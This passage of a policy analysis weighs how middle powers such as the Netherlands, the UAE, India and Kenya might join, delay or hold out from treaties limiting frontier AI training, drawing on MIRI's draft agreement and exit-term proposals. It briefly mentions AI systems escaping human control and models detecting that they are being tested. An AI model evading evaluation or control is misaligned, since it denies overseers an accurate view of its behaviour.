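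Supporters can answer that no bribe would tempt a government that expects superintelligence to end in human extinction or permanent rule by one power. That may be true, but all the important members would have to share that expectation, and keep it after elections. The 20 percent threshold does not help much either, because it delays the members' own duties, but Washington could retaliate as soon as they signed.

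Timing makes the plan harder still. Trade restrictions work best while the superpowers think superintelligence is far off, because a government that expected a decisive advantage within two or three years might accept enormous losses to get it. But most middle powers would probably not agree to something this drastic until they thought the danger was close.

### A deal led by the United States and China

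*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) begins with the United States and China instead. It is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. Because the two superpowers would be in charge, a middle power would not have to fear American retaliation for joining.

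The draft would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ to train, so developers could not train another model on that scale. Any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Even at full speed, sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level.

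These limits would stop some middle powers' own projects. Brookings describes Noetra, a Japanese effort to build AI models for robots and industry, which has investment from 44 companies and organisations and plans to use about 27,500 newer Nvidia chips. Even if each chip counted as only one H100, the cluster would be more than 1,700 times the unmonitored limit. Noetra could use it under inspection for existing models and small approved training runs, but not to catch up with the frontier.

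An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues expect that it might later admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", but they want to keep it small so that it can act quickly. Joining early would therefore give a state no claim to a seat. Its technology would matter more, as it does for seats on the IAEA's Board.

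A state outside the Council would also be accepting rules that others could change. According to MIRI, a technical body could adjust the thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk, unless the Council objected. These changes could be large. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. If the draft's limits on research failed to slow this, the ban's threshold would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ within five years to keep stopping equally capable models, which is below the level at which monitoring now begins.

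The draft leaves many details to annexes that negotiators would write later, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left its inspection terms to later agreements. A middle power with large data centres could follow West Germany's example by signing early and waiting to see the annexes before ratifying.

To persuade outsiders to join, MIRI proposes letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work and giving poorer countries technical help and money toward their costs. States that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and members would refuse to import their AI services. MIRI's *Summary* adds that, if other methods failed, states could carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence.

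The effect of waiting would depend on how many chips a country had. MIRI expects the founders to do much of the early monitoring, when it costs most, which would make joining later cheaper for small countries. A country with few data centres could therefore wait while the founders did that work, but one that had built its economy around data centres could not wait long, because it would be unable to replace its chips as they wore out.

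Outsiders would have some leverage, but probably not for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, China would catch up in about six months. If both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The superpowers could sign without anyone else, but they would soon need the countries that might catch up to join too. Those countries would be bargaining with two governments prepared to use sanctions, so they would do better to ask for a Council seat before the text was final.

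Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. The incident mechanism that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 resembles that first stage, though neither government has accepted a halt.

### Holding out for access or aid

A country with no frontier developer can object that a limit on training would let the United States and China keep the models they had already built, while it would give up the chance to build its own. Non-nuclear states had a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Pakistan raised the same concern about AI when it warned of gatekeeping. On this argument, a government should refuse to sign until it gets something in return, such as computing power, training for its specialists or reliable access to the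 best models. The ozone fund shows that holdouts can win such terms.

Forethought, a research organisation, makes a related argument that would also suit richer middle powers. It advises them to keep as much economic and military leverage as they can, and to insist on buying frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. It says they should then use that leverage to ensure that any superintelligence would refuse to help the United States or China disempower them. This is an unusual demand because the concession would be a property of the AI system itself. Outsiders could not rely on it unless they could inspect how the developer had trained the system.

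Promises of access are easier to check but can be just as fragile. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model, less than two weeks before the American order of June 2026 cut off foreign access. A holdout would therefore do better to ask for things that are hard to take back, such as trained staff, models it can run on its own machines, or votes. Developing countries got half the votes on the ozone fund's committee, which probably protected them better than a promise of money would have.

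The ozone comparison has a weakness, however, because China and India could have ruined the ozone agreement by making more refrigerators, while a country without advanced chips cannot build superintelligence. MIRI argues that many of the problems outsiders could cause would disappear if they had no chips. A poor country that stayed out of a US-Chinese deal might receive no offer. It would have more to bargain with under the middle-power plan, because that plan needs its population.

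Waiting makes more sense for a state whose bargaining position is improving. Vietnam wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1 to 8 percent in ten years, according to the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge. If it succeeds, other governments will have more reason to want its cooperation. But ten years is a long time in AI, and Winter-Levy warns that countries that wait for total clarity may be too late to benefit.

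Winter-Levy recommends building leverage before the future is clear. The article sorts possible futures by how fast frontier AI advances and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives. Control of a supply-chain chokepoint is useful in nearly all of these futures and most useful in the most dangerous ones, such as a world in which a few American companies pull far ahead and Washington restricts their models. A government can build this leverage before deciding whether to sign any agreement.

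Holding out also makes sense only if someone has asked the country to join. Many African governments have had little part in writing AI rules, and a refusal from a state that nobody has consulted has little influence. Such a government may do better to take part in the talks from the start and delay only its ratification.

### Leaving frontier AI to the superpowers

Leicht thinks all these plans overrate what middle powers can do, because no American government will let other countries decide how its companies develop AI. The EU has already delayed enforcement of its AI Act several times, and Leicht expects it to back down whenever a rule seriously burdens an American developer, because the developer can ask Washington for help. Foreign rules have the best chance when officials settle them quietly, but AI is now too prominent for that.

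Trying to improve frontier safety through a treaty may also do harm. A government that uses its limited influence this way has less left for its own needs. Americans may see a foreign treaty as an attempt to regulate their economy without their consent, which would make safety rules less popular in the Western country that most needs them.

Leicht wants middle powers to prepare for AI's effects instead. Criminals may target these countries' citizens early, because the countries are rich and their governments have been slow to prepare. Income may also move from local workers to American AI companies, which a middle power cannot easily tax. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

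This approach is attractive mainly because it does not depend on anyone else's cooperation. A country that secures its hospitals against cyberattacks gets most of the benefit itself, so it has little reason to free-ride on others' efforts.

But Leicht concedes more to the other side than the conclusion suggests. Leicht writes that countries in the semiconductor supply chain have "real leverage", although using it to halt AI development would be economically suicidal. The economic damage is a good argument against an embargo, but a much weaker one against a modest request, such as a place on an inspection body in return for help with tracking chips, which the superpowers might want anyway.

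Preparing at home, such as by defending hospitals, would also do little to protect a country if a developer lost control of a superintelligent system, which is the danger that most worries supporters of a treaty. Leicht's advice is therefore most convincing to a government that thinks loss of control is unlikely, or that is sure it cannot change the odds. Leicht accepts that middle powers might influence AI development again if they became stronger, so part of the disagreement is about what to do first.

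Later events have given both sides some support. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft promised in Paris to install shutdown mechanisms, although the American government did not sign. Companies will evidently make some promises to foreign governments. But nobody has yet tried to enforce them, so Leicht's prediction about what would happen then is untested.

### Cooperation short of a treaty

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) looks for a less demanding form of cooperation. It compares two responses to AI models that can find and exploit software flaws. A middle power can align itself with one superpower, offering that country's companies data, energy or special treatment in return for access, or it can coordinate with other middle powers. The article, published nine days before the American order of 12 June, warned that alignment would not guarantee access to the best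 models in a crisis.

Coordination would begin with the existing network of AI testing institutes, which could share information about threats and support teams that respond to attacks across borders. Governments could also negotiate with AI companies as a bloc, because the companies need their customers' trust and do not want the systems everyone uses to crash. Switzerland, Singapore and Britain could host private channels for emergencies.

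A government could join most of this early and give up little, because it would accept no limit on its companies. The contacts would be useful even if no treaty followed. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, named France, Germany and Canada as partners and said many other countries wanted to learn from the British institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to support such cooperation.

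The arrangement is easy to join partly because it doesn't address the hardest problem, which is securing access to companies' models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. But the institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models and relies on their goodwill. If one of the world's most experienced institutes can lose access whenever a company or the US government changes its mind, its partners cannot count on seeing its results. Binding rules could fix this only if they applied in the countries where the developers are.

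Brookings goes further and suggests that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool money and computing power. They would share large training runs, testing and some data, while each keeps control over how it uses the results. They would also promise to buy systems from one another for hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Brookings puts the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds come to tens of billions.

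Even this might provoke Washington. Brookings points out that the draft State Department letter against "duplicative initiatives" never names China, so it could apply to a project run entirely by American allies. The letter's most likely immediate target was WAICO, which Kazakhstan joined while also signing Pax Silica. A middle power could therefore face some of the political backlash a bloc would draw without gaining the power to enforce an agreement as a bloc could.

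Brookings also advises suppliers against using lithography machines or memory chips as leverage, because that would invite a confrontation. The middle-power plan depends on such leverage. A compromise is possible, since an indispensable supplier may get better treatment without threatening anyone. But its partners will worry less about losing supply if it has ruled out ever refusing to sell.

In December, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that Britain could use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, but that it would also need the support of the United States and China. Middle powers could prepare a common position before the G20 meets. Even if the superpowers ignored it, it might still be useful after a serious accident, when governments would want something they could adopt quickly.

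### What the exit terms change

All these choices are less risky if a state can reverse them. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how a limit on the computing power used to train AI should end. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed but some weaker AI developers have not.

Finke's agreement would last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

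The notice period is based on how quickly companies can build frontier data centres. The fastest build so far took about four months, so a member would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

| Agreement | Notice | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Extraordinary events |
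| MIRI's draft | 12 months | The leaver helps to neutralise its large chip clusters |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| Paris Agreement on climate | 12 months | No notice in the first three years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | No exit during an armed conflict that involves the leaver |

A notice period for withdrawal of twelve months rather than four can make joining early worse than waiting. In the earlier example of the value of waiting, an agreement was equally likely to be good, worth 10, or bad, and joining at once brought an extra 1. Suppose a member loses 6 for each year it remains bound by a bad agreement. With four months' notice it loses 2, so joining now is worth 5 on average, the same as waiting. With twelve months' notice it loses 6, and joining now is worth only 3.

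Leaving under MIRI's draft would be harder than giving twelve months' notice. By the end of that period, the state would have lost its large clusters and would need at least four more months to build a data centre, assuming it could buy the chips. Other members could still act against it if they thought it was racing towards superintelligence. The terms are strict because an easy exit would let a member prepare in secret and then leave. But a government that is unsure about the draft should treat joining as close to permanent.

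A short notice period for withdrawal also helps some members much more than others. The United States could leave Finke's agreement and resume frontier training within months, because it would still have the companies and data centres. A middle power that had cancelled its own AI project would have nothing comparable to resume. Before joining, a middle power could therefore ask for longer notice from states with frontier developers, or for the right to restart its project as soon as one of them gave notice.

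Under Finke's five-year term, a state that joined in the fourth year could still take part in deciding the conditions for relaxing the limit, as France and China took part in the 1995 decision to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the founders would have set up the organisation that drafted those conditions. Finke also suggests that if unanimity seemed too difficult, a chosen group of members could approve the next phase for everyone. Before signing, a middle power should find out whether it would be in that group, because otherwise it would have no veto over when the superpowers resumed.

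## How the answer differs between kinds of middle power

A government's best choice depends on what it would bring to an AI agreement and what others could do to it if it stayed out. The Netherlands has a supplier that advanced chipmakers cannot replace, while Kenya has neither advanced chips nor a developer near the frontier. The table compares five kinds of middle power. Its entries are judgments about a hypothetical agreement, since no binding agreement to limit frontier AI exists yet.

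| Kind of state | Is it pivotal? | Can others withhold benefits? | Value of its asset over time | Cost of complying now | Can it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment suppliers (Netherlands, Japan, South Korea) | Yes, for limits on chips | Partly | Falls slowly | High if China is outside | Yes, but customers may not return |
| Data centre hosts (United Arab Emirates) | Not yet | Almost entirely | Rises, then falls as chips age | Low until the centres are built | Only if it can replace its chips |
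| Large markets (India, Brazil) | India in some agreements | Partly | Rises slowly | Low, apart from lost ambitions | Fairly easily |
| Testing states (Britain, Canada, Singapore) | No | Yes, access to models | Falls quickly | Low | Yes, but its tests would suffer |
| Access seekers (Kenya, Indonesia) | No | Yes | Little to lose | Low, mostly officials' time | Easily |

### Suppliers of equipment and parts

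The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of commercial extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) puts ASML's share of the market for immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips, at 98.7 percent. An agreement to limit the world's supply of AI chips could hardly work without the Netherlands.

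Japan and South Korea are harder to replace together than separately. Japan supplies wafers and other materials, and South Korea leads in high-bandwidth memory, but the American company Micron makes that memory too. South Korea would also give up more than the Netherlands under a limit on training. According to a count cited by Brookings, South Korea produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 for the United States and 35 for China.

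All three countries depend on American models and cloud services, so the United States could retaliate if they withheld supplies. American rules also apply to some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology.

Chinese competition should erode the Dutch position only slowly. Low and colleagues used ASML's own history to estimate that China will make chips commercially with its own immersion DUV machines in the mid 2030s and with its own EUV machines in the late 2030s. They also cite an analyst who expects "pre-commercial" Chinese EUV machines by 2030. The two forecasts are closer than they look, because ASML had pre-commercial EUV machines in 2006 and chipmakers did not use EUV commercially until 2019. In October 2026 a Chinese start-up showed a prototype EUV light source, which is only one part of a machine with more than 100,000 components. *China's 90%-localized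 EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the light source three to five years from mass production.

China has started to produce its own immersion DUV machines, but only about five a year compared with ASML's 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Analysts in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) thought ASML's dominance was safe unless the United States intervened. Suppliers therefore have time to bargain with China, but may not have time to bargain with the United States.

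### Hosts of large computing centres

The United Arab Emirates is planning five gigawatts of AI data centres, one of the largest projects outside the United States. The first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). At about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, this first 4 percent of the plan could run roughly 100,000 advanced chips, far more than the 16 at which MIRI's draft agreement would begin monitoring.

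The United Arab Emirates is not pivotal yet, because developers could put the chips intended for its data centres elsewhere. It would matter more once those centres were full, because a developer could use them to get around a limit that applied only in America and China.

Most of the technology comes from American companies. To get it, the Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. In July 2026 the United States let the Emirati government and approved companies buy advanced chips without a licence, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The Commerce Department cited Emirati help during the strikes on Iran, so the Emirates seems to have won this concession more by being a political ally than by negotiating skilfully over AI. The United States could withdraw it with a new regulation.

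G42, the main AI company in the United Arab Emirates, plans to become an American company, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (2026). If it did, Washington could regulate much of the country's AI capacity directly, regardless of which agreements the Emirates had signed.

War has also made the asset less secure. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the country in March, and officials are redesigning the project as a network of protected sites.

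Compliance costs least before construction, when engineers can still design monitoring into the buildings. It would cost much more after the country had paid for the power supply, since the full project could use as much electricity as a quarter of current national demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. A host in this position should join early if an agreement includes the United States, and should ask for a written commitment to supply chips before it signs, because it would have much less leverage once the buildings were finished and it had no chips to put in them.

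### Large markets outside both blocs

India has about 18 percent of the world's people and Brazil between 2 and 3 percent. India would therefore be nearly indispensable to a middle-power bloc with a population threshold, while several other countries could take Brazil's place. A deal that restrained only American and Chinese developers would not require either country to join.

The two countries can delay joining with less risk than most middle powers. AI companies want access to their markets, which should become more valuable as incomes rise. An outside government could still cut both countries off from the best closed models, but Chinese open-weight models would give their companies a partial substitute.

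Neither country has a frontier developer, so a limit on training would have little effect on them today but would make it harder for them to build one later. India might well refuse a rule that preserved the existing ranking of countries, as it refused the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But India won its nuclear trade waiver after building the weapons that the treaty would have denied it. If it stayed outside an AI agreement that controlled chips, it might be unable to build frontier AI.

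India has good reason to help draft an agreement but delay signing until it gets something durable, such as votes or computing centres on its own territory. Brazil would probably do better to join early alongside other large developing countries. A joint position would help both countries, although India's first choice was to sign the Pax Silica declaration and Brazil's was to sign the WAICO agreement.

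### States with strong testing institutes

Britain coordinates the network of state testing institutes, Singapore has led several of its joint exercises, and Canada helped found it. An agreement would not fail if one of them stayed away. Their advantage is that they can offer a workable testing method while other governments are still deciding what to test.

That advantage may not last long. A test can become useless once new models pass every item or detect that they are being tested. An institute also needs continued access to new models, which a company or the US government can end.

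States with AI safety institutes, such as Britain, Canada and Singapore, should join early, while negotiators are still choosing methods. Once members have adopted one country's test, they have little reason to switch to another country's slightly better one. Compliance would be less of a burden for Singapore than for Canada, which is home to the developer Cohere, or Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. All three could leave easily, but their institutes would find it harder to keep up without their partners' results.

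### States that mainly want access and protection

Indonesia has about 285 million people and mines more than half the world's nickel, so it has something to offer in a supply-chain pact. But nickel gives it very little influence over how developers train their models. Kenya has less to offer, apart from its experience in the testing network.

Other governments and companies can deny both countries advanced models, cloud computing, training and warnings about dangerous incidents. Neither country would have to change much at home in return for these. Joining would mainly take the time of a few qualified officials, which a small ministry may find very hard to spare.

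Neither country is likely to get a private deal by joining late. Both should join the drafting early and ask for rights that every member would get, much as small countries shared in the ozone fund that China and India had held out for. A right to be told about incidents on their own territory would be especially useful.

### A worked decision for the Netherlands

Suppose that in 2027 a group of American allies drafts a safety agreement with the United States but without China. Members would have to stop selling and servicing chipmaking machines in countries that haven't joined. The Dutch government can join now or wait a year.

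| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Other makers of commercial EUV machines | None | Known |
| ASML's sales, third quarter of 2026 | €11.7 billion | Known |
| ASML's net profit, same quarter | €5 billion | Known |
| China's share of ASML's sales in 2026 | About 20 percent | Estimated by ASML |
| Yearly profit from China | About €4 billion | Estimated |
| Commercial chipmaking with Chinese EUV machines | Late 2030s | Estimated |
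| Chance that the United States imposes similar limits anyway | *p* | Unknown |
| Value of what others would offer for Dutch consent | *V* | Unknown |
| Share of Chinese customers who would return after a Dutch exit | No figure | Unknown |

The sales and profit figures come from Quell (2026), *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. The €4 billion estimate comes from multiplying the quarter's figures by four and assuming that Chinese sales are as profitable as others. It is probably too high, because the quarter was a record and ASML might sell some of the machines elsewhere. It also measures ASML's profit, which is only a rough guide to the national loss.

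The United States may act through the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would push allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment or face American restrictions. It would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. Allies would have 150 days to comply, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*. In late November, lawmakers wanted to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress was due to consider in December.

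If the Netherlands agrees now, it gets *V* and loses €4 billion in the first year. If it waits and the bill becomes law, it loses the €4 billion anyway and gets nothing, assuming for simplicity that the law applies at once. If the bill fails, it keeps its Chinese sales for a year and then gets *V*. The restrictions apply from the second year in every case. Agreeing now is better if, in billions of euros,

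*V* > 4 × (1 − *p*) / *p*

| Chance of American action | Offer that makes agreeing now worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 20% | More than €16 billion |
| 50% | More than €4 billion |
| 80% | More than €1 billion |

A credible American threat therefore makes it attractive to settle early, even for a modest offer, but a government that gives in may face another demand the following year. The Dutch have another option. If the bill passes, they plan to ask Washington not to enforce it and to work with the EU on a response that could include countermeasures (Ma 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, citing Reuters). A credible EU threat would lower *p* and strengthen the case for waiting.

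Goodwill alone has achieved little so far. The Netherlands signed the Pax Silica declaration on 23 June 2026, the same day as the European Commission. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that the Dutch cabinet hoped its reputation as a reliable partner would persuade Congress that the existing controls were enough. Five months later the bill was still pending. The Dutch government should therefore count only written promises towards *V*.

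The Netherlands' decision changes if China joins the agreement, because ASML could then keep most of its Chinese sales and the Dutch government might only have to record where each machine went. In that case, the Netherlands should accept the agreement early and ask for a vote on future equipment rules.

Either way, the Netherlands should work with its European partners to help draft the agreement from the start, and ratify it only after the promises are in the text. If it later left the agreement, ASML would still have its factories, but some Chinese customers might have switched to domestic machines.

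### A worked decision for Kenya

The same agreement would require almost nothing of Kenyan companies. In this example, Kenya's yearly cost of taking part is 1, and the other values are multiples of it.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan frontier developers | None | Known |
| National computing capacity | No figure | Unknown |
| Yearly cost of taking part | 1 | The unit of measurement; actual cost unknown |
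| Yearly benefits that members could reserve for themselves | 4 | Estimated for illustration |
| Chance that members would deny these benefits to outsiders | 50% assumed | Unknown |
| Chance that someone would pay Kenya to join after a year's delay | 5% | Estimated for illustration |

Joining a year early gives Kenya benefits that it would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of missing. These are worth 2 on average, or 1 after subtracting the cost of joining early. Kenya has only a one in twenty chance of being paid for holding out, so the payment would have to be at least 20 to match that gain. Nobody has an obvious reason to offer that much, since the agreement would work without Kenya.

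The least certain figure here is the 50 percent chance that Kenya would miss out by waiting. Kenya should join early if that chance is above 25 percent. Below that, it would lose by joining early unless it valued a say in the drafting. Kenya's other partnerships may lower the figure. *EU and Kenya Agree AI Cooperation and Close Data Adequacy Talks* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the two agreed in November 2026 to explore a shared computing facility for Kenyan start-ups and researchers. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a cooperation framework between Kenya and the company. If those arrangements supplied computing power and training anyway, membership would add less.

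Kenya has a standing Cabinet committee that coordinates AI policy and could manage the decision about joining (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya's Cabinet forms AI committee, adopts outsourcing policy*). The committee could ask for two or three specific benefits, including notice of incidents, and recommend joining once the draft agreement guaranteed them to every member. Joining would not require Kenya to dismantle anything, and it could leave later.

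Kenya would be unlikely to get a better offer even by delaying for ten years. For the Netherlands, a delay of one year could be worth billions of euros, or it could end with Congress imposing the terms.

### Between joining and refusing

A government can take part in an agreement without accepting all of it at once. Each of the following choices suits some states much better than others.

A government that helps draft an agreement but doesn't sign it can influence the text without being bound by it. The United States did this with the seabed rules and still has a council seat reserved for it. Other negotiators will make concessions to such a state only if they think it may eventually join, so this approach suits India or Japan better than Kenya.

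Signing but delaying ratification worked for West Germany, which waited for acceptable nuclear inspection terms. A country that does this needs to name a condition that others can meet. The Netherlands, for example, could make ratification conditional on the right to service certain machines. If a small state delays without explaining why, others might not notice.

A government worried about losing business to a rival can make its commitment conditional on other states' commitments, as China did when it held back its chemical weapons ratification until the United States was ready. South Korea could promise to apply a training limit once the United States and China did. But if every state makes such a promise and none moves first, no limit takes effect. The promises need a common trigger, such as a date on which all the named states deposit their ratifications.

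**Observer status** gives a state information and a chance to speak, but usually no vote. China and India attended the ozone talks as observers while they held out. Singapore could use observer status to follow WAICO's work on standards without joining. It would be a poor choice for a state that expected to need protection from the final rules, because an observer cannot block them.

States that are weak on their own can **join as a bloc**. Argentina and Brazil did so with nuclear inspections and kept a role for their own inspectors. The disadvantage is that joining this way is slower. Brookings reports that the EU joined Pax Silica only after France dropped its initial opposition, so the Netherlands, which had decided to move with Europe, had to wait for the least willing government.

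**Belonging to rival groups** lets a state compare offers, as Brazil did when it backed a rival UN cybercrime treaty and later joined the Budapest Convention. But one side may demand exclusivity. According to Brookings, the draft American letter against "duplicative initiatives" was addressed to the 35 signatories of a June 2026 US statement on AI, a wider group than Pax Silica.

Kenya has signed the WAICO agreement, and its main risk is ratifying too early. If there were a one in five chance that the United States would respond by withdrawing cooperation worth 10 units to Kenya, the expected loss would be 2 units. Early ratification would have to bring Kenya more than that, perhaps through a say in the organisation's first budget. Kenya cannot estimate this gain until China explains what members will receive, so it loses little by waiting a few months.

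### When an asset or a rule expires first

Many earlier holdouts had years to bargain. West Germany ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than five years after signing it, and Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol almost seven years after its adoption. A state with an AI asset may have much less time. The table assumes that a state could use each asset to win a concession worth 10 today. The yearly changes in that value are invented, but their ranking follows from the evidence above.

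| Asset | Assumed change each year | Concession it could win in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | −10% | 8.1 |
| A data centre that cannot replace its chips | −30% | 4.9 |
| Testing expertise without new models to test | −50% | 2.5 |
| A large, growing market | +5% | 11.0 |

The testing state loses three quarters of its bargaining power if it delays two years, while the equipment supplier loses only a fifth. India could gain slightly by waiting, provided the other states still needed its market.

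The lithography figure may also be too optimistic because a ban on new machines would not affect the chips already in data centres. Chipmakers have to install and adjust a new machine before it can produce chips, and those chips then have to reach a data centre. If developers could build a dangerous system with existing chips, Dutch consent would be worth far less to an agreement, even if ASML still had no competitor.

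Concessions can also become outdated. If algorithms improve as fast as MIRI's draft assumes, after two years a developer will need only a ninth of the computing power to reach the same capability. Suppose South Korea spent those two years winning permission for training runs just below a fixed limit. By then, other members might consider runs of that size dangerous and want to lower the limit. A vote on later changes to the limit would probably be worth more than an exemption from the original limit.

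Fast progress also gives governments a reason to wait briefly, because they may learn in six months whether a testing method works or whether members really share their computing power. That can justify waiting until a set point, such as the publication of the inspection rules, but not waiting indefinitely, unless the state is among the few whose assets are gaining value.
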